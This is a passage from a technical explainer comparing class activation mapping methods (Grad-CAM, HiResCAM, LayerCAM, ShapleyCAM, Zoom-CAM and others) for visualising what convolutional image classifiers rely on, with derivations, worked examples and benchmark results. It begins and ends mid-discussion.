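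Squaring the score gives the share of the heatmap's total squared brightness that falls in the blind area, which is about 5% for a score of 22.7. Grad-CAM's error is usually a secondary patch rather than the main feature of the heatmap. But the patch falls on an animal of the predicted class, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the network had used both animals.

The test also understates the error. The head ignores nine rows of cells, but the measure covers only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, which correspond to just over three rows of cells. Brightness in the other ignored rows doesn't count as error, because the pixels there can still influence the score through cells higher up.

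### Why HiResCAM scores zero

HiResCAM's map is zero in the bottom cells because the head multiplies those cells by zero. Changing one of them has no effect on the score, so its gradient is exactly zero. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives zero however active the cell is. This would hold for any image, any training run and any other method that uses the same product.

A single weight generally can't achieve this, because darkening a map in the blind area also darkens it in the visible area. The contributions of different maps might cancel in the blind area, but the methods don't ensure that they do. The same argument applies to LIFT-CAM, which wasn't part of the experiment.

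HiResCAM's heatmap is exact about cells but can be wrong about pixels, a drawback Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report. The heatmap is zero for all nine rows of ignored cells, and after upsampling this blacks out the bottom 61% of the picture. Only 24% of the picture is invisible to the network. The other 37%, a band across the middle, can affect the score through the receptive fields of the upper cells, yet HiResCAM always shows it as irrelevant. Much of this influence is probably weak, since the edges of a receptive field have little effect.

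Avoiding the blind area is also only a minimum requirement, because a method that filled the top of the heatmap with random values and left the bottom black would get a perfect score.

### How much the test says about ordinary networks

The researchers deliberately cut the network so that it ignores part of the image, which few real classifiers do completely. An ordinary VGG-16 has nonzero weights for every cell, so Grad-CAM's error there is a matter of degree. Grad-CAM makes locations too bright where the head makes little use of a pattern, and too dim where the head relies on it. The experiment shows that this error can be visible in a network with realistic accuracy, but it covers only one trained network and can't show how large the error is in an unmodified one.

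For ResNets and other classifiers with global average pooling, the test is much weaker evidence about Grad-CAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But in a ResNet, the linear layer comes after the pooling, so it has no separate weights for the bottom of the image to set to zero, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list extending the theory to ResNets as future work.

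Some networks have blind spots by design. In the harbour seal detector, most of the grid has little or no influence on the score of any one box, much like the bottom rows in the modified VGG-16.

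## A separate weight for every location in the last layer

In the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM left the network's blind area completely dark because it weights each cell by its own gradient. For a head made of one fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM's map shows exactly how much each location added to the class score. The proof doesn't extend to deeper heads, where the same formula can give a blank heatmap even though the network detected plenty of evidence.

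### The weight tensor

The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so a backward pass produces 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 gradients. They form a tensor, here a block of numbers with three dimensions (feature map, row and column), which has the same shape as the layer's output. Grad-CAM reduces this block to 2,048 weights, but HiResCAM uses all of it:

1. Pass the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ and the class score $S^c$.
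2. Compute the gradient $g^k_{ij}$ of the class score at every cell.
3. Multiply each cell by its own gradient.
4. At each location, add up the products from all the feature maps.

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k g^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The finished map has one value per location, because step 4 merges the feature maps. As with Grad-CAM, users then normally set negative values to zero, rescale the map and enlarge it. The method takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM, since both need one forward and one backward pass.

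Within a single feature map, HiResCAM can strengthen one cell, erase another and reverse the sign of a third. Draelos and Carin point out that the formula also works for feature maps with more than two spatial dimensions, such as those from medical scans.

### Why the cells add up to the class score

Suppose the head is one fully connected layer, with a weight $W^k_{ij}$ for each cell and a constant term $b^c$, called the bias. The class score is then

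$$S^c=b^c+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}W^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

Only one term of the sum contains any given cell, and that term grows by $W^k_{ij}$ for each unit of activation. The gradient $g^k_{ij}$ therefore equals $W^k_{ij}$. Putting this into HiResCAM's formula and adding up all the locations gives

$$\sum_{i,j}H^c_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\sum_k W^k_{ij}\,A^k_{ij}=S^c-b^c.$$

The map leaves out the bias. Draelos and Carin consider this correct because the bias is the same for every image and so contains no information about a particular one.

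A heatmap can add up to the class score and still have wrong values at individual locations. In the earlier example with a fully connected head, XGrad-CAM's heatmap added up to the class score, but half of that total was in a cell that had no effect on the score. HiResCAM's values are also correct individually, because the terms of the sum don't interact. Setting all the feature maps to zero at one location lowers the class score by exactly $H^c_{ij}$, whatever the other cells contain. Draelos and Carin compare this to linear regression, where multiplying each input by its coefficient shows how much that input added to the prediction. Here the inputs are the cells of the feature maps.

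The displayed heatmap no longer sums to the correct total, because it omits the negative contributions and rescales the rest. Only the raw map has the actual contributions.

The guarantee also covers only the class score, not the probability. Oh and Noh's objection to CAM weights therefore applies here too, because adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes the maps but not the probabilities. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) proves that an arbitrary grid of numbers can shift HiResCAM's maps in this way.

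The paper's remedy, ContrastiveCAM, subtracts the map of a competing class, which cancels any shift the two maps share. The resulting map explains why the network scored one class higher than the other. HiResCAM's map is still exact for the score of a single class.

### Where the guarantee ends

Two fully connected layers with nothing between them are equivalent to a single one, so the proof would still hold. But there is usually a ReLU between them, as in VGG-16. For a given image, each hidden unit is either on or off, so the head behaves like a single linear layer for small changes. HiResCAM's map then sums to the class score minus a term that comes from the biases and depends on which units are on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of such methods, describes the same gap for gradients at individual pixels and notes that a complete breakdown must explicitly include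 the bias contributions.

A bigger problem is that emptying a cell can switch hidden units on or off. The cell's value in the map is then no longer the amount by which the score would fall. A small example shows how large the error can get. Take one feature map with two active cells, $x=4$ and $y=3$, and a head with two layers:

$$S=5-\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x-y).$$

The score equals $x+y$ up to a maximum of 5. Since $x+y=7$, the score is 5, and a small change in either activation doesn't affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, and HiResCAM's map is blank. But the score would fall to 3 if the first cell were set to zero, to 4 if the second were, and to 0 if both were.

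This effect, called saturation, is one reason Score-CAM avoids gradients. The original paper, *Score-CAM* (2019), names the flat part of the ReLU as one cause. Max pooling can hide evidence in a similar way. If two neighbouring cells hold 5 and 4.9, only the 5 passes through and has a gradient. HiResCAM gives the 5 all the credit, although removing it would hardly change the score, because the 4.9 would pass through instead.

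A zero gradient therefore shows only that a small change to the cell would have no effect. In the test with the blind area, the researchers had cut the connections to the lower cells, so even a large change to those cells would have had no effect. In an ordinary network with a deeper head, a dark cell may be unimportant or may belong to a saturated group.

One remedy is to average the gradients over a series of activations between zero and their actual values. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first 5/7 of the way from (0, 0) to (4, 3) and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient by the activations gives 4 × 5/7 ≈ 2.9 and 3 × 5/7 ≈ 2.1, which add up to the score of 5. Integrated Grad-CAM applies a related idea to Grad-CAM. According to Eshghi and colleagues, this makes the heatmap less dependent on the gradient at a single point.

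In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) propose Expected Grad-CAM, a version that averages over altered inputs. They prove that completeness, meaning that the contributions add up correctly, is necessary and sufficient for weights that minimise an error measure they call infidelity. But completeness alone doesn't put the contributions in the right cells, as XGrad-CAM's map showed.

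The test with the blind area showed that, even with a single fully connected layer, the guarantee applies to cells rather than pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly notes that CAM methods in general explain an intermediate layer and then enlarge the result.

Some vision transformers average the final patches, while others read their output from the CLS token, an additional element that collects information from all the patches. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, which agree under global average pooling, gave different maps for a transformer with a CLS token. Per-location weights can matter in such transformers, but the proof doesn't apply because the token gathers its information through nonlinear attention layers.

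For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with the simple pooled head that CAM requires, or HiResCAM on a network whose head is a single fully connected layer. As far as they know, no gradient-based method is guaranteed to produce a correct, class-specific heatmap for every convolutional network and every layer.

### Tests on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using their variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which have no global average pooling. They trained the networks on 7,087 photographs with labels for 20 classes but no object outlines. The validation set had 1,449 photographs and 2,148 object outlines.

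They first measured the distance between each method's map and the locations that the network used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because the reference map is HiResCAM's own product, which the proof shows to be correct for these heads. Grad-CAM's distances ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet variant. These distances confirm that averaging the gradients changes the map in trained networks as well as in constructed examples, but it's hard to tell from them how different two heatmaps would look.

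They also measured the average IoU with the outlines:

| Class | DenseNet-121 variant: Grad-CAM | DenseNet-121 variant: HiResCAM | ResNet-34 variant: Grad-CAM | ResNet-34 variant: HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 29.4% | 28.9% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| Aeroplane | 30.6% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Bird | 25.4% | 31.4% | 29.4% | 30.9% |
| Person | 29.9% | 28.4% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Sofa | 32.0% | 26.3% | 36.3% | 28.3% |

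Grad-CAM was slightly ahead overall, but HiResCAM did better for 9 of the 20 classes on the DenseNet variant. Its leads there were largest for birds and aeroplanes, the classes where Grad-CAM's maps differed most from the locations the model used.

Draelos and Carin conclude from HiResCAM's low figures that both networks made some use of backgrounds and related objects. That is plausible, but the coarse grid must also account for part of the mismatch, because even if a network used only the bird, its map would show a blob that doesn't follow the bird's outline.

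Forty-two online workers compared the two versions of the heatmap side by side for 250 combinations of image and class, without knowing which method had produced which. They judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five workers answered each question, for a total of 3,750 judgements.

More workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight than HiResCAM's as smoother for all 20 classes, as more focused on the object for 18 and as bigger for 16. For dogs, 71% of the answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger and 14% rated HiResCAM's as bigger. For potted plants, the figures were 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. In one photograph of a potted plant, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the picture that the network had used. So finer weights don't always produce a tighter heatmap, because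 an exact map has to be wide if the classifier relies on a wide area.

All the judgements were of the ResNet variant, where Grad-CAM's lead in IoU was larger, so the preference for Grad-CAM's focus may be weaker on the other network.

Draelos and Carin traced the calculation for one photograph to see where the extra area came from. Grad-CAM had put too much weight on a few feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. They suggest that this tendency makes Grad-CAM useful for producing rough outlines to train other networks, but not for explaining a prediction.

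*Through the Static*, the study of malware images, used heatmaps from both methods to mask the less important areas of the images, then trained new classifiers on what was left. The classifiers performed better with masks from HiResCAM than with masks from Grad-CAM. This suggests that HiResCAM's highlights contained more useful information about the type of malware, but a new classifier can use different evidence from the original classifier that produced the heatmap.

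### Chest scans

In a chest scan, a misplaced highlight can land on the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, developed AxialNet, a network that detects more than 80 abnormalities in CT scans, three-dimensional images made up of slices. AxialNet divides a scan's 405 slices into 135 groups of three and processes each group separately with the same convolutional layers. One fully connected layer then scores each group for every abnormality, and the scan's score for each abnormality is the average over all the groups.

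The original proof does not quite cover AxialNet because of this final average, so the paper extends it. Averaging divides each weight in the head by the number of groups, here 135. The gradient at each cell is therefore $W^k_{ij}/135$, and HiResCAM's values still add up to the score minus the bias.

Because AxialNet processes the groups separately, the cells from one group can't contain information from another. HiResCAM therefore shows exactly how much each group of slices in the scan contributed, not only how much each cell did. Within a group, receptive fields still overlap, so a cell over the lung may have responded partly to the heart next to it.

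Draelos and Carin show two examples of lung abnormalities in which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. The network and the scans were the same, so Grad-CAM would have led a doctor to suspect a fault that the network didn't have. The examples don't show how often this happens.

Since the gradients are the head's weights divided by a constant, AxialNet can compute HiResCAM maps during training without an extra backward pass. Draelos and Carin used this to add a penalty whenever cells outside the relevant organs raised the score for an abnormality. They identified the relevant organs automatically, from radiology reports and outlines of the lungs and heart. The penalty improved localisation of abnormalities to the correct organs by 33%. This gain came from changing what the network learned, so it isn't evidence that HiResCAM's heatmaps are more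 precise than Grad-CAM's.

### HiResCAM as an approximate Shapley value

For deeper heads, HiResCAM's values have a game-theoretic interpretation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) treats each location in the grid as a player, whereas LIFT-CAM treats each feature map as one. A location joins the game when its cells in all the feature maps change from zero to their actual values, and its Shapley value is again its average credit over all orders of joining.

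A 7 × 7 grid has $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, possible combinations of locations, far too many to test. Cai therefore estimates the score from the gradients at the full set of activations. Write $x$ for the list of all activations, $x_T$ for the same list when only the locations in group $T$ have joined, and $g$ for the gradients at $x$. The estimate is

$$S(x_T)\approx S(x)+g\cdot(x_T-x).$$

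When location $j$ joins, the estimate changes by $g\cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ contains only that location's activations. This amount doesn't depend on which locations joined earlier, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged:

$$\phi_j\approx g\cdot x_j=\sum_k g^k_j\,A^k_j.$$

The right-hand side is HiResCAM's value for that location. With a single fully connected layer, the estimate is exact, so HiResCAM gives the true Shapley values. Grad-CAM generally doesn't, because it replaces each gradient with the average for its feature map.

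With other heads, the error can be large. In the saturated example, the first cell raises the score by 4 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 3. The second cell's Shapley value is 2, but HiResCAM gives both cells 0. Cai argues that the map distributes the total score among the locations. Exact Shapley values do this, but estimates based on a single gradient may not.

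### ShapleyCAM

Cai improves the estimate by including second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the activations change. Write $Q$ for the table of second derivatives for every pair of activations. The new estimate is

$$\phi_j\approx g\cdot x_j-\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Q\,x_j.$$

For example, suppose the score is the product of two cells with values 2 and 3. The score is 6, and the gradients are 3 and 2. HiResCAM assigns 6 to each cell, for a total of 12, which is twice the score. The correction subtracts 3 from each, leaving 3 for each cell. These are the exact Shapley values, since neither cell contributes anything without the other.

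The method needs only the product of $Q$ and the activations, which takes one more backward pass, so it doesn't have to store the whole table. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM.

Plain ShapleyCAM averages the corrected gradients within each feature map, so each map gets a single weight. ShapleyCAM-H is the version with a separate weight for each location.

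The correction can't fix saturation caused by a ReLU. A head made of linear layers and ReLUs is linear near almost any set of activations, so its second derivatives there are zero. In the saturated example, ShapleyCAM-H would also give 0 for both cells.

On most of the convolutional networks that Cai tested, the correction would do nothing if the heatmap explained the class score. But Cai's experiments explain a different quantity, ReST, which is the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability. The probability comes from softmax, which is curved, so the second derivatives aren't zero. For HiResCAM or Grad-CAM, using ReST changes the map for class $c$ to

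$$H^{\text{ReST}}=H^c+\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\,(H^c-H^d),$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of another class $d$. The sum subtracts the maps of competing classes, much as ContrastiveCAM does, and gives more weight to likelier ones. Cai keeps the first term because the sum almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain, as in one photograph of an axolotl. The first term also means that a shift shared by all the classes still affects the map.

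The main measure in the experiments was ADCC, scored here from 0 to 100. The maps in the table come from the last convolutional layer or, for the transformer Swin-T, from a layer at the start of its last block. The baseline gives each feature map a random weight between −1 and 1.

| Network | Random weights | HiResCAM | ShapleyCAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.92 | 78.74 | 78.80 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 44.93 | 74.85 | 75.02 |
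| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.96 | 80.32 | 80.74 |
| Swin-T | 46.54 | 24.62 | 43.08 |

The correction added less than half a point on each of the three convolutional networks. EfficientNet gained the most. It uses a smooth activation function where the other two use ReLUs, so its second derivatives don't come from softmax alone. Differences this small mean little on ADCC, since the trivial heatmap from Domeniconi and colleagues would score about 75.

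Swin-T gained 18 points, but both methods still did worse than random weights. Cai suggests that a simple approximation can't capture the transformer's attention layers, where each patch's output depends on many others.

Changing the score that Grad-CAM explains affected Average Drop much more than adding the second-derivative correction. On ResNet-18, Average Drop fell from 30.2% to 18.7% when Cai switched from the class score to ReST, while the correction changed it by only 0.02 points. The switch also made the heatmaps broader, raising their average brightness from about 28% to 39%, which by itself tends to lower Average Drop.

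The experiments also show that per-location weights are sensitive to the choice of layer. On VGG-16, HiResCAM's ADCC was 78.4 with maps from just before the final pooling and 48.6 with maps from the last convolutional layer. Cai describes the later layer as a ReLU, but a ReLU alone can't explain the difference, because the cells it sets to zero have a zero gradient anyway. A more likely cause is VGG-16's last max-pooling layer, if the higher score came from maps after it. Before this layer, at most about one cell in four has a nonzero gradient, so HiResCAM's map has many dark gaps.

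### Other methods with a weight per location

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) notes that CAM weights can be "in scalar or matrix form". In matrix form, each feature map has its own matrix of weights, and these matrices together form a weight tensor. Several papers use matrix weights, but only some compute the same thing as HiResCAM.

*Exploring Strategies for Personalized Radiation Therapy* (Peng, Jiang and Timmerman, 2025) uses HiResCAM's exact formula under the name "pixel-wise CAM". Its network predicts from an MRI scan whether a brain tumour will shrink by at least 20% within three months of radiation treatment. The paper suggests that the highlighted areas in tumours that don't respond may be resistant to radiation and might need a higher dose.

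Their network's head has two fully connected layers, however. If a nonlinear function follows the first layer, the proof doesn't apply, and a dark area may still have influenced the prediction. Peng and colleagues chose this method over Grad-CAM because its maps showed more detail, but they warn that the maps tend to be noisy or fragmented and sensitive to small changes in the image. The study covered only 69 tumours. Its table compares the network's accuracy with that of older prediction models, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps are right.

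MS-CAM, from *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), is a method for radar images that uses two sets of weights. It multiplies each cell by its gradient, ignoring negative gradients, and later multiplies the whole feature map by a single weight. If that weight comes from Grad-CAM, the method counts the gradients twice. In the earlier example with a pooled head, each left cell contributed six times as much to the score as each right cell, but using both weights would make the ratio 18 to 1.

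Like HiResCAM, SplitCAM, from *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), multiplies activations by weights and adds the products cell by cell. But it first splits the network into two streams and takes both the activations and the weights from these streams, so their values differ from HiResCAM's.

Another option is to build the tensor from two smaller sets of weights. *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features* (2015), a paper on image search, gives each cell the weight $\alpha_{ij}\beta_k$, the product of one number for the location and one for the feature map. For ResNet-50's last layer, this takes 49 + 2,048 = 2,097 numbers instead of 100,352. But every feature map then has to share the same pattern of important locations. If two visual patterns appear all over the image, and the head uses one only at the top and the other only at the bottom, weights of this form can't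 represent this.

Draelos and Carin point out that applying HiResCAM's cell-by-cell product to the pixels of the image gives an older method, Gradient × Input. Its maps have one value per pixel, but they are so noisy that they look much the same whichever class they are supposed to explain.

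## Per-location weights in earlier layers

HiResCAM weights every cell of ResNet-50's last layer separately, but its heatmap still has only 49 values. The first of the network's four stages produces feature maps of 56 × 56, or 3,136, cells, each covering a square of 4 × 4 pixels. A seal that fills one cell of the last layer would fill 64 cells in these maps.

Per-location weights also make a difference in more networks at earlier layers, because the gradients there vary by location even in networks that use global average pooling. But gradients get noisier the further back they propagate, and some researchers attribute Grad-CAM's poor heatmaps in early layers to this noise rather than to its use of a single weight per feature map.

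### Why Grad-CAM fails in early layers

Grad-CAM can be computed at any layer. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) computed it at each of the five stages of VGG-16 for PASCAL VOC photographs, turned the heatmaps into object outlines, and compared these with hand-drawn outlines. The average IoU was 25.3% at the last stage, 14.0% one stage earlier and 10.1% at the first stage.

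Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur all over a picture. Suppose an early layer has two feature maps of two cells each, where the left cell lies over a dog and the right cell over a fence. An edge filter responds to both, with $E=(3,3)$, and a fur filter responds only to the dog, with $F=(2,0)$. A later filter combines them, and the class score is the average of its two cells:

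$$S=\tfrac12\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(E_i+2F_i-4)=\tfrac12(3+0)=1.5.$$

At the fence, the later filter is switched off, so both gradients there are zero. At the dog, the gradient is 0.5 for the edge map and 1 for the fur map. Grad-CAM averages these with the zeros to get weights of 0.25 and 0.5, and its heatmap is

$$0.25\,(3,3)+0.5\,(2,0)=(1.75,\;0.75).$$

The map highlights the fence, although its edges added nothing to the score. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient gives $(3.5,\,0)$, so the fence is no longer highlighted. The total is 3.5 rather than 1.5 because the product omits the constant −4 inside the ReLU. HiResCAM therefore no longer accounts exactly for the score in early layers, even when the head starts with average pooling.

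Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) make the same argument against single weights in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*. An early feature map can be active on both the target and other objects, and a single weight can't separate them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) blame the gradients instead in *Relevance-CAM*. The gradient at a cell in an early layer sums the effects of a huge number of paths through the later layers, and each ReLU along a path either passes or blocks it. A slight change in the image switches some ReLUs on or off, so the gradient changes abruptly. In deep networks, the gradients for similar inputs can look almost unrelated, a problem known as shattered gradients.

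Lee and colleagues plotted Grad-CAM's weights for a photograph of a tench (a fish). In the last stage, the weights were concentrated on feature maps that showed the fish. One stage earlier, the weights were noisy and much flatter, and even the map with the largest weight didn't highlight the fish. Grad-CAM had weighted the wrong feature maps, which is a different error from weighting the right ones but spreading them over the fence.

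### LayerCAM

In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, proposed weighting each cell by its own gradient, but only where that gradient is positive. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*, which applies CAM methods to networks that recognise voices, gives the formula as

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The inner ReLU is the only difference from HiResCAM, apart from the usual outer ReLU that removes negative values at the end. If the feature maps have already passed through a ReLU, the outer ReLU does nothing, because no term in the sum can be negative.

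In the earlier example with a fully connected head, HiResCAM's map had contributions of 4, 2, 0 and −2, which add up to the class score of 4. LayerCAM ignores the negative gradient at the bottom right and gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is 6, so LayerCAM's map no longer accounts exactly for the score, and a cell that lowered the score looks the same as one that had no effect. On screen the two heatmaps would be identical, since HiResCAM's negative values are normally set to zero too. They differ when the same location has evidence both for and against the class. If one feature map contributes 3 there and another contributes −3, HiResCAM shows 0 and LayerCAM shows 3, even though setting the activations at that location to zero would leave the score unchanged.

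In return, LayerCAM is less speckled when gradients are noisy. Suppose each location has 256 active feature maps, as many as the first stage of ResNet-50 produces, each with an activation of 1 and a gradient of +1 or −1 at random. HiResCAM's values would vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 16, so roughly half the cells would be dark and the rest would vary widely in brightness. LayerCAM's values would vary around 128 with a standard deviation of 8, so its map would look nearly smooth.

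But that smooth value of 128 reflects only how active the feature maps are, not the class. Real gradients aren't pure noise, but to the extent that they are noisy, a clean LayerCAM heatmap from an early layer partly shows where the image has strong edges.

This is less of a problem for Jiang and colleagues' purpose, which was to locate objects accurately using networks trained only on whole-image labels. They presented LayerCAM as a way to collect location information from coarse to fine. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) report in *Region-CAM* that their method correctly named and located the object in 51.7% of ImageNet validation images, 4.5 points more than LayerCAM. They criticize LayerCAM's heatmaps for showing several separate bright points on the same object.

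### Zoom-CAM

*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) had already applied per-location weights to intermediate layers. It starts from the original CAM formula, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's cells. Each of those cells is a weighted sum of cells one layer earlier, after a ReLU. If the set of active ReLUs stays fixed, the score is also a weighted sum of the earlier cells, and each cell's weight is its gradient.

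Zoom-CAM therefore multiplies activations by gradients cell by cell, adds the products across feature maps and sets negative totals to zero. This is the same product HiResCAM uses, applied to an earlier layer. Unlike LayerCAM, it lets negative gradients cancel positive ones at the same location. The derivation omits the constant terms that made the attribution wrong in the dog and fence example.

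The full method computes a heatmap for each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and keeps the highest value at every position. Shi and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM on the ImageNet validation set:

| Method | Threshold for the box | Error with one guess | Error with five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15% of the maximum | 61.95% | 52.35% |
| Zoom-CAM | 25% of the maximum | 59.11% | 48.64% |

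The network named the wrong class in 31.87% of the images, whichever heatmap was used. Badly placed boxes therefore account for 30.1 points of the single-guess error with Grad-CAM and 27.2 points with Zoom-CAM, a reduction of about a tenth.

The different thresholds make even this gain uncertain. A lower threshold gives a larger box, and Grad-CAM might have done better at 25%. The baseline was also weak. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a single-guess error of 56.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, lower than Zoom-CAM's. The two teams may have prepared the images differently, but the two Grad-CAM figures differ by almost twice Zoom-CAM's improvement.

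When Shi and colleagues used one layer at a time, the last layer located objects best, even though the early layers had far more cells. Adding earlier layers to the last one lowered the error further, and most of the improvement came from the last two layers.

Zoom-CAM improved object outlines by similar amounts. On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-50, the average IoU was 38.8% for Zoom-CAM, 38.2% for Score-CAM, 37.1% for Grad-CAM and 35.5% for Grad-CAM++. A segmentation network trained on Zoom-CAM's outlines reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for the same network trained on CAM's. Shi and colleagues left tests of faithfulness for later work.

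### LayerCAM at different depths

Qiu and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of layer depths. They computed heatmaps from three pooling layers of VGG-16 and tested them on 2,000 ImageNet images. For Average Drop, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest heatmap values and blurred the rest, so a heatmap couldn't score better just by being brighter overall.

| Method | Average Drop, 14 × 14 cells | Average Drop, 56 × 56 cells | Insertion minus deletion, 14 × 14 cells | Insertion minus deletion, 56 × 56 cells |
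|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 83.8% | 0.285 | 0.064 |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 57.1% | 0.394 | 0.214 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 30.8% | 0.466 | 0.429 |

At 56 × 56 cells, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were close to useless, while LayerCAM's got only slightly worse. LayerCAM's insertion score fell from 0.566 to 0.513, but its deletion score improved from 0.100 to 0.085. Novello and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave another method a finer grid, so some of the change probably comes from the finer detail itself, and the small decline may overstate the loss of faithfulness.

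However, having 16 times as many cells didn't concentrate the heatmap on the object. In a separate test on 500 pictures, 49.3% of LayerCAM's brightness fell inside the object's box at 14 × 14 cells and 48.2% at 56 × 56. For Grad-CAM, the shares were 32.4% and 30.8%. A box is a crude way to judge fine detail, but a much sharper map should still have more of its brightness inside the box.

LayerCAM differs from Grad-CAM in two ways in these tests, because it also discards negative gradients. Grad-CAM++ discards them too, before adding up what is left within each feature map, so a comparison with Grad-CAM++ comes closer to isolating the single weight. Domeniconi and colleagues ran both methods on the shallowest stage of four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and their composite score, ARCC, where higher is better:

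| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

LayerCAM beat Grad-CAM++ on all four. The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 to 0.36 for LayerCAM, so the averages don't reliably show which method will do better on a particular picture. If those deviations measure variation between pictures, each average is still accurate to about 0.01, and LayerCAM's lead is not due to chance.

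Some of LayerCAM's lead may also come from ARCC directly rewarding compact heatmaps. LayerCAM can leave parts of a feature map dark, while Grad-CAM++ has to light up all of it. Two methods with one weight per feature map each did better than LayerCAM on one network. ShapleyCAM did so by a wide margin on VGG11, and Score-CAM did so on Swin-Tiny, a transformer, so a separate weight for every cell evidently isn't the only way to get a usable heatmap from an early layer.

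### MS-CAM

MS-CAM, the December 2025 method for radar images, combines LayerCAM's weights with a single weight for each feature map. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* justifies this on the grounds that early layers respond to both target and background, and that a weight for the whole map can't suppress the background.

Between the two weightings, MS-CAM enlarges each feature map to an intermediate size and multiplies it by a shrunken copy of the radar image. This multiplication makes it hard to tell where the detail in its heatmaps comes from. Ships and aircraft usually reflect radar strongly and appear bright against dark water or tarmac, so multiplying by the image would give even a shapeless blob the outline of a ship, whether or not the classifier used that outline.

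The evidence doesn't separate these effects. The paper compares heatmaps for 14 images by eye, using a ResNet-50 trained on 3,200 satellite radar images of aircraft and three kinds of ship. MS-CAM's heatmaps covered the targets more completely than those of five other methods and showed details such as the bow and stern of ships. In early layers, they had less background noise than LayerCAM's. The paper gives no faithfulness scores and doesn't test the method without the copy of the image.

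It also used the heatmaps to draw boxes around targets. A threshold of 45% of the maximum worked well for one image, while 30% let in too much background. The best threshold varied so much between images that the paper suggests adjusting it for each one.

### Relevance-CAM

Relevance-CAM keeps one weight per feature map but doesn't calculate it from gradients. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each cell divides its share among the cells that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. Write $x_i$ for the value of an earlier cell, $w^+_{ij}$ for its weight to the later cell $j$, with negative weights set to zero, and $R_j$ for the later cell's share. The earlier cell receives

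$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i w^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w^+_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

For example, suppose a later cell has a share of 6, and two earlier cells contributed 2 and 1 to it. Those cells receive shares of 4 and 2, so the total stays the same. The shares change more smoothly than gradients do because they depend on the sizes of the activations as well as on which ReLUs are on.

Plain LRP tends to highlight every object in a picture, whichever class it is explaining. Lee and colleagues therefore start with the score $z_t$ for the target class and give each of the other $N-1$ classes $-z_t/(N-1)$, which removes what the classes have in common. They then add up the relevance within each feature map and use the sum as its weight:

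$$\alpha^c_k=\sum_{i,j}R^k_{ij},\qquad L^c=\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k.$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass. On ResNet-50's last layer, a heatmap took 0.03 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for Score-CAM.

Lee and colleagues measured the overlap between heatmaps and object boxes at all four stages of ResNet-50, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. The grid sizes below assume the usual 224-pixel input.

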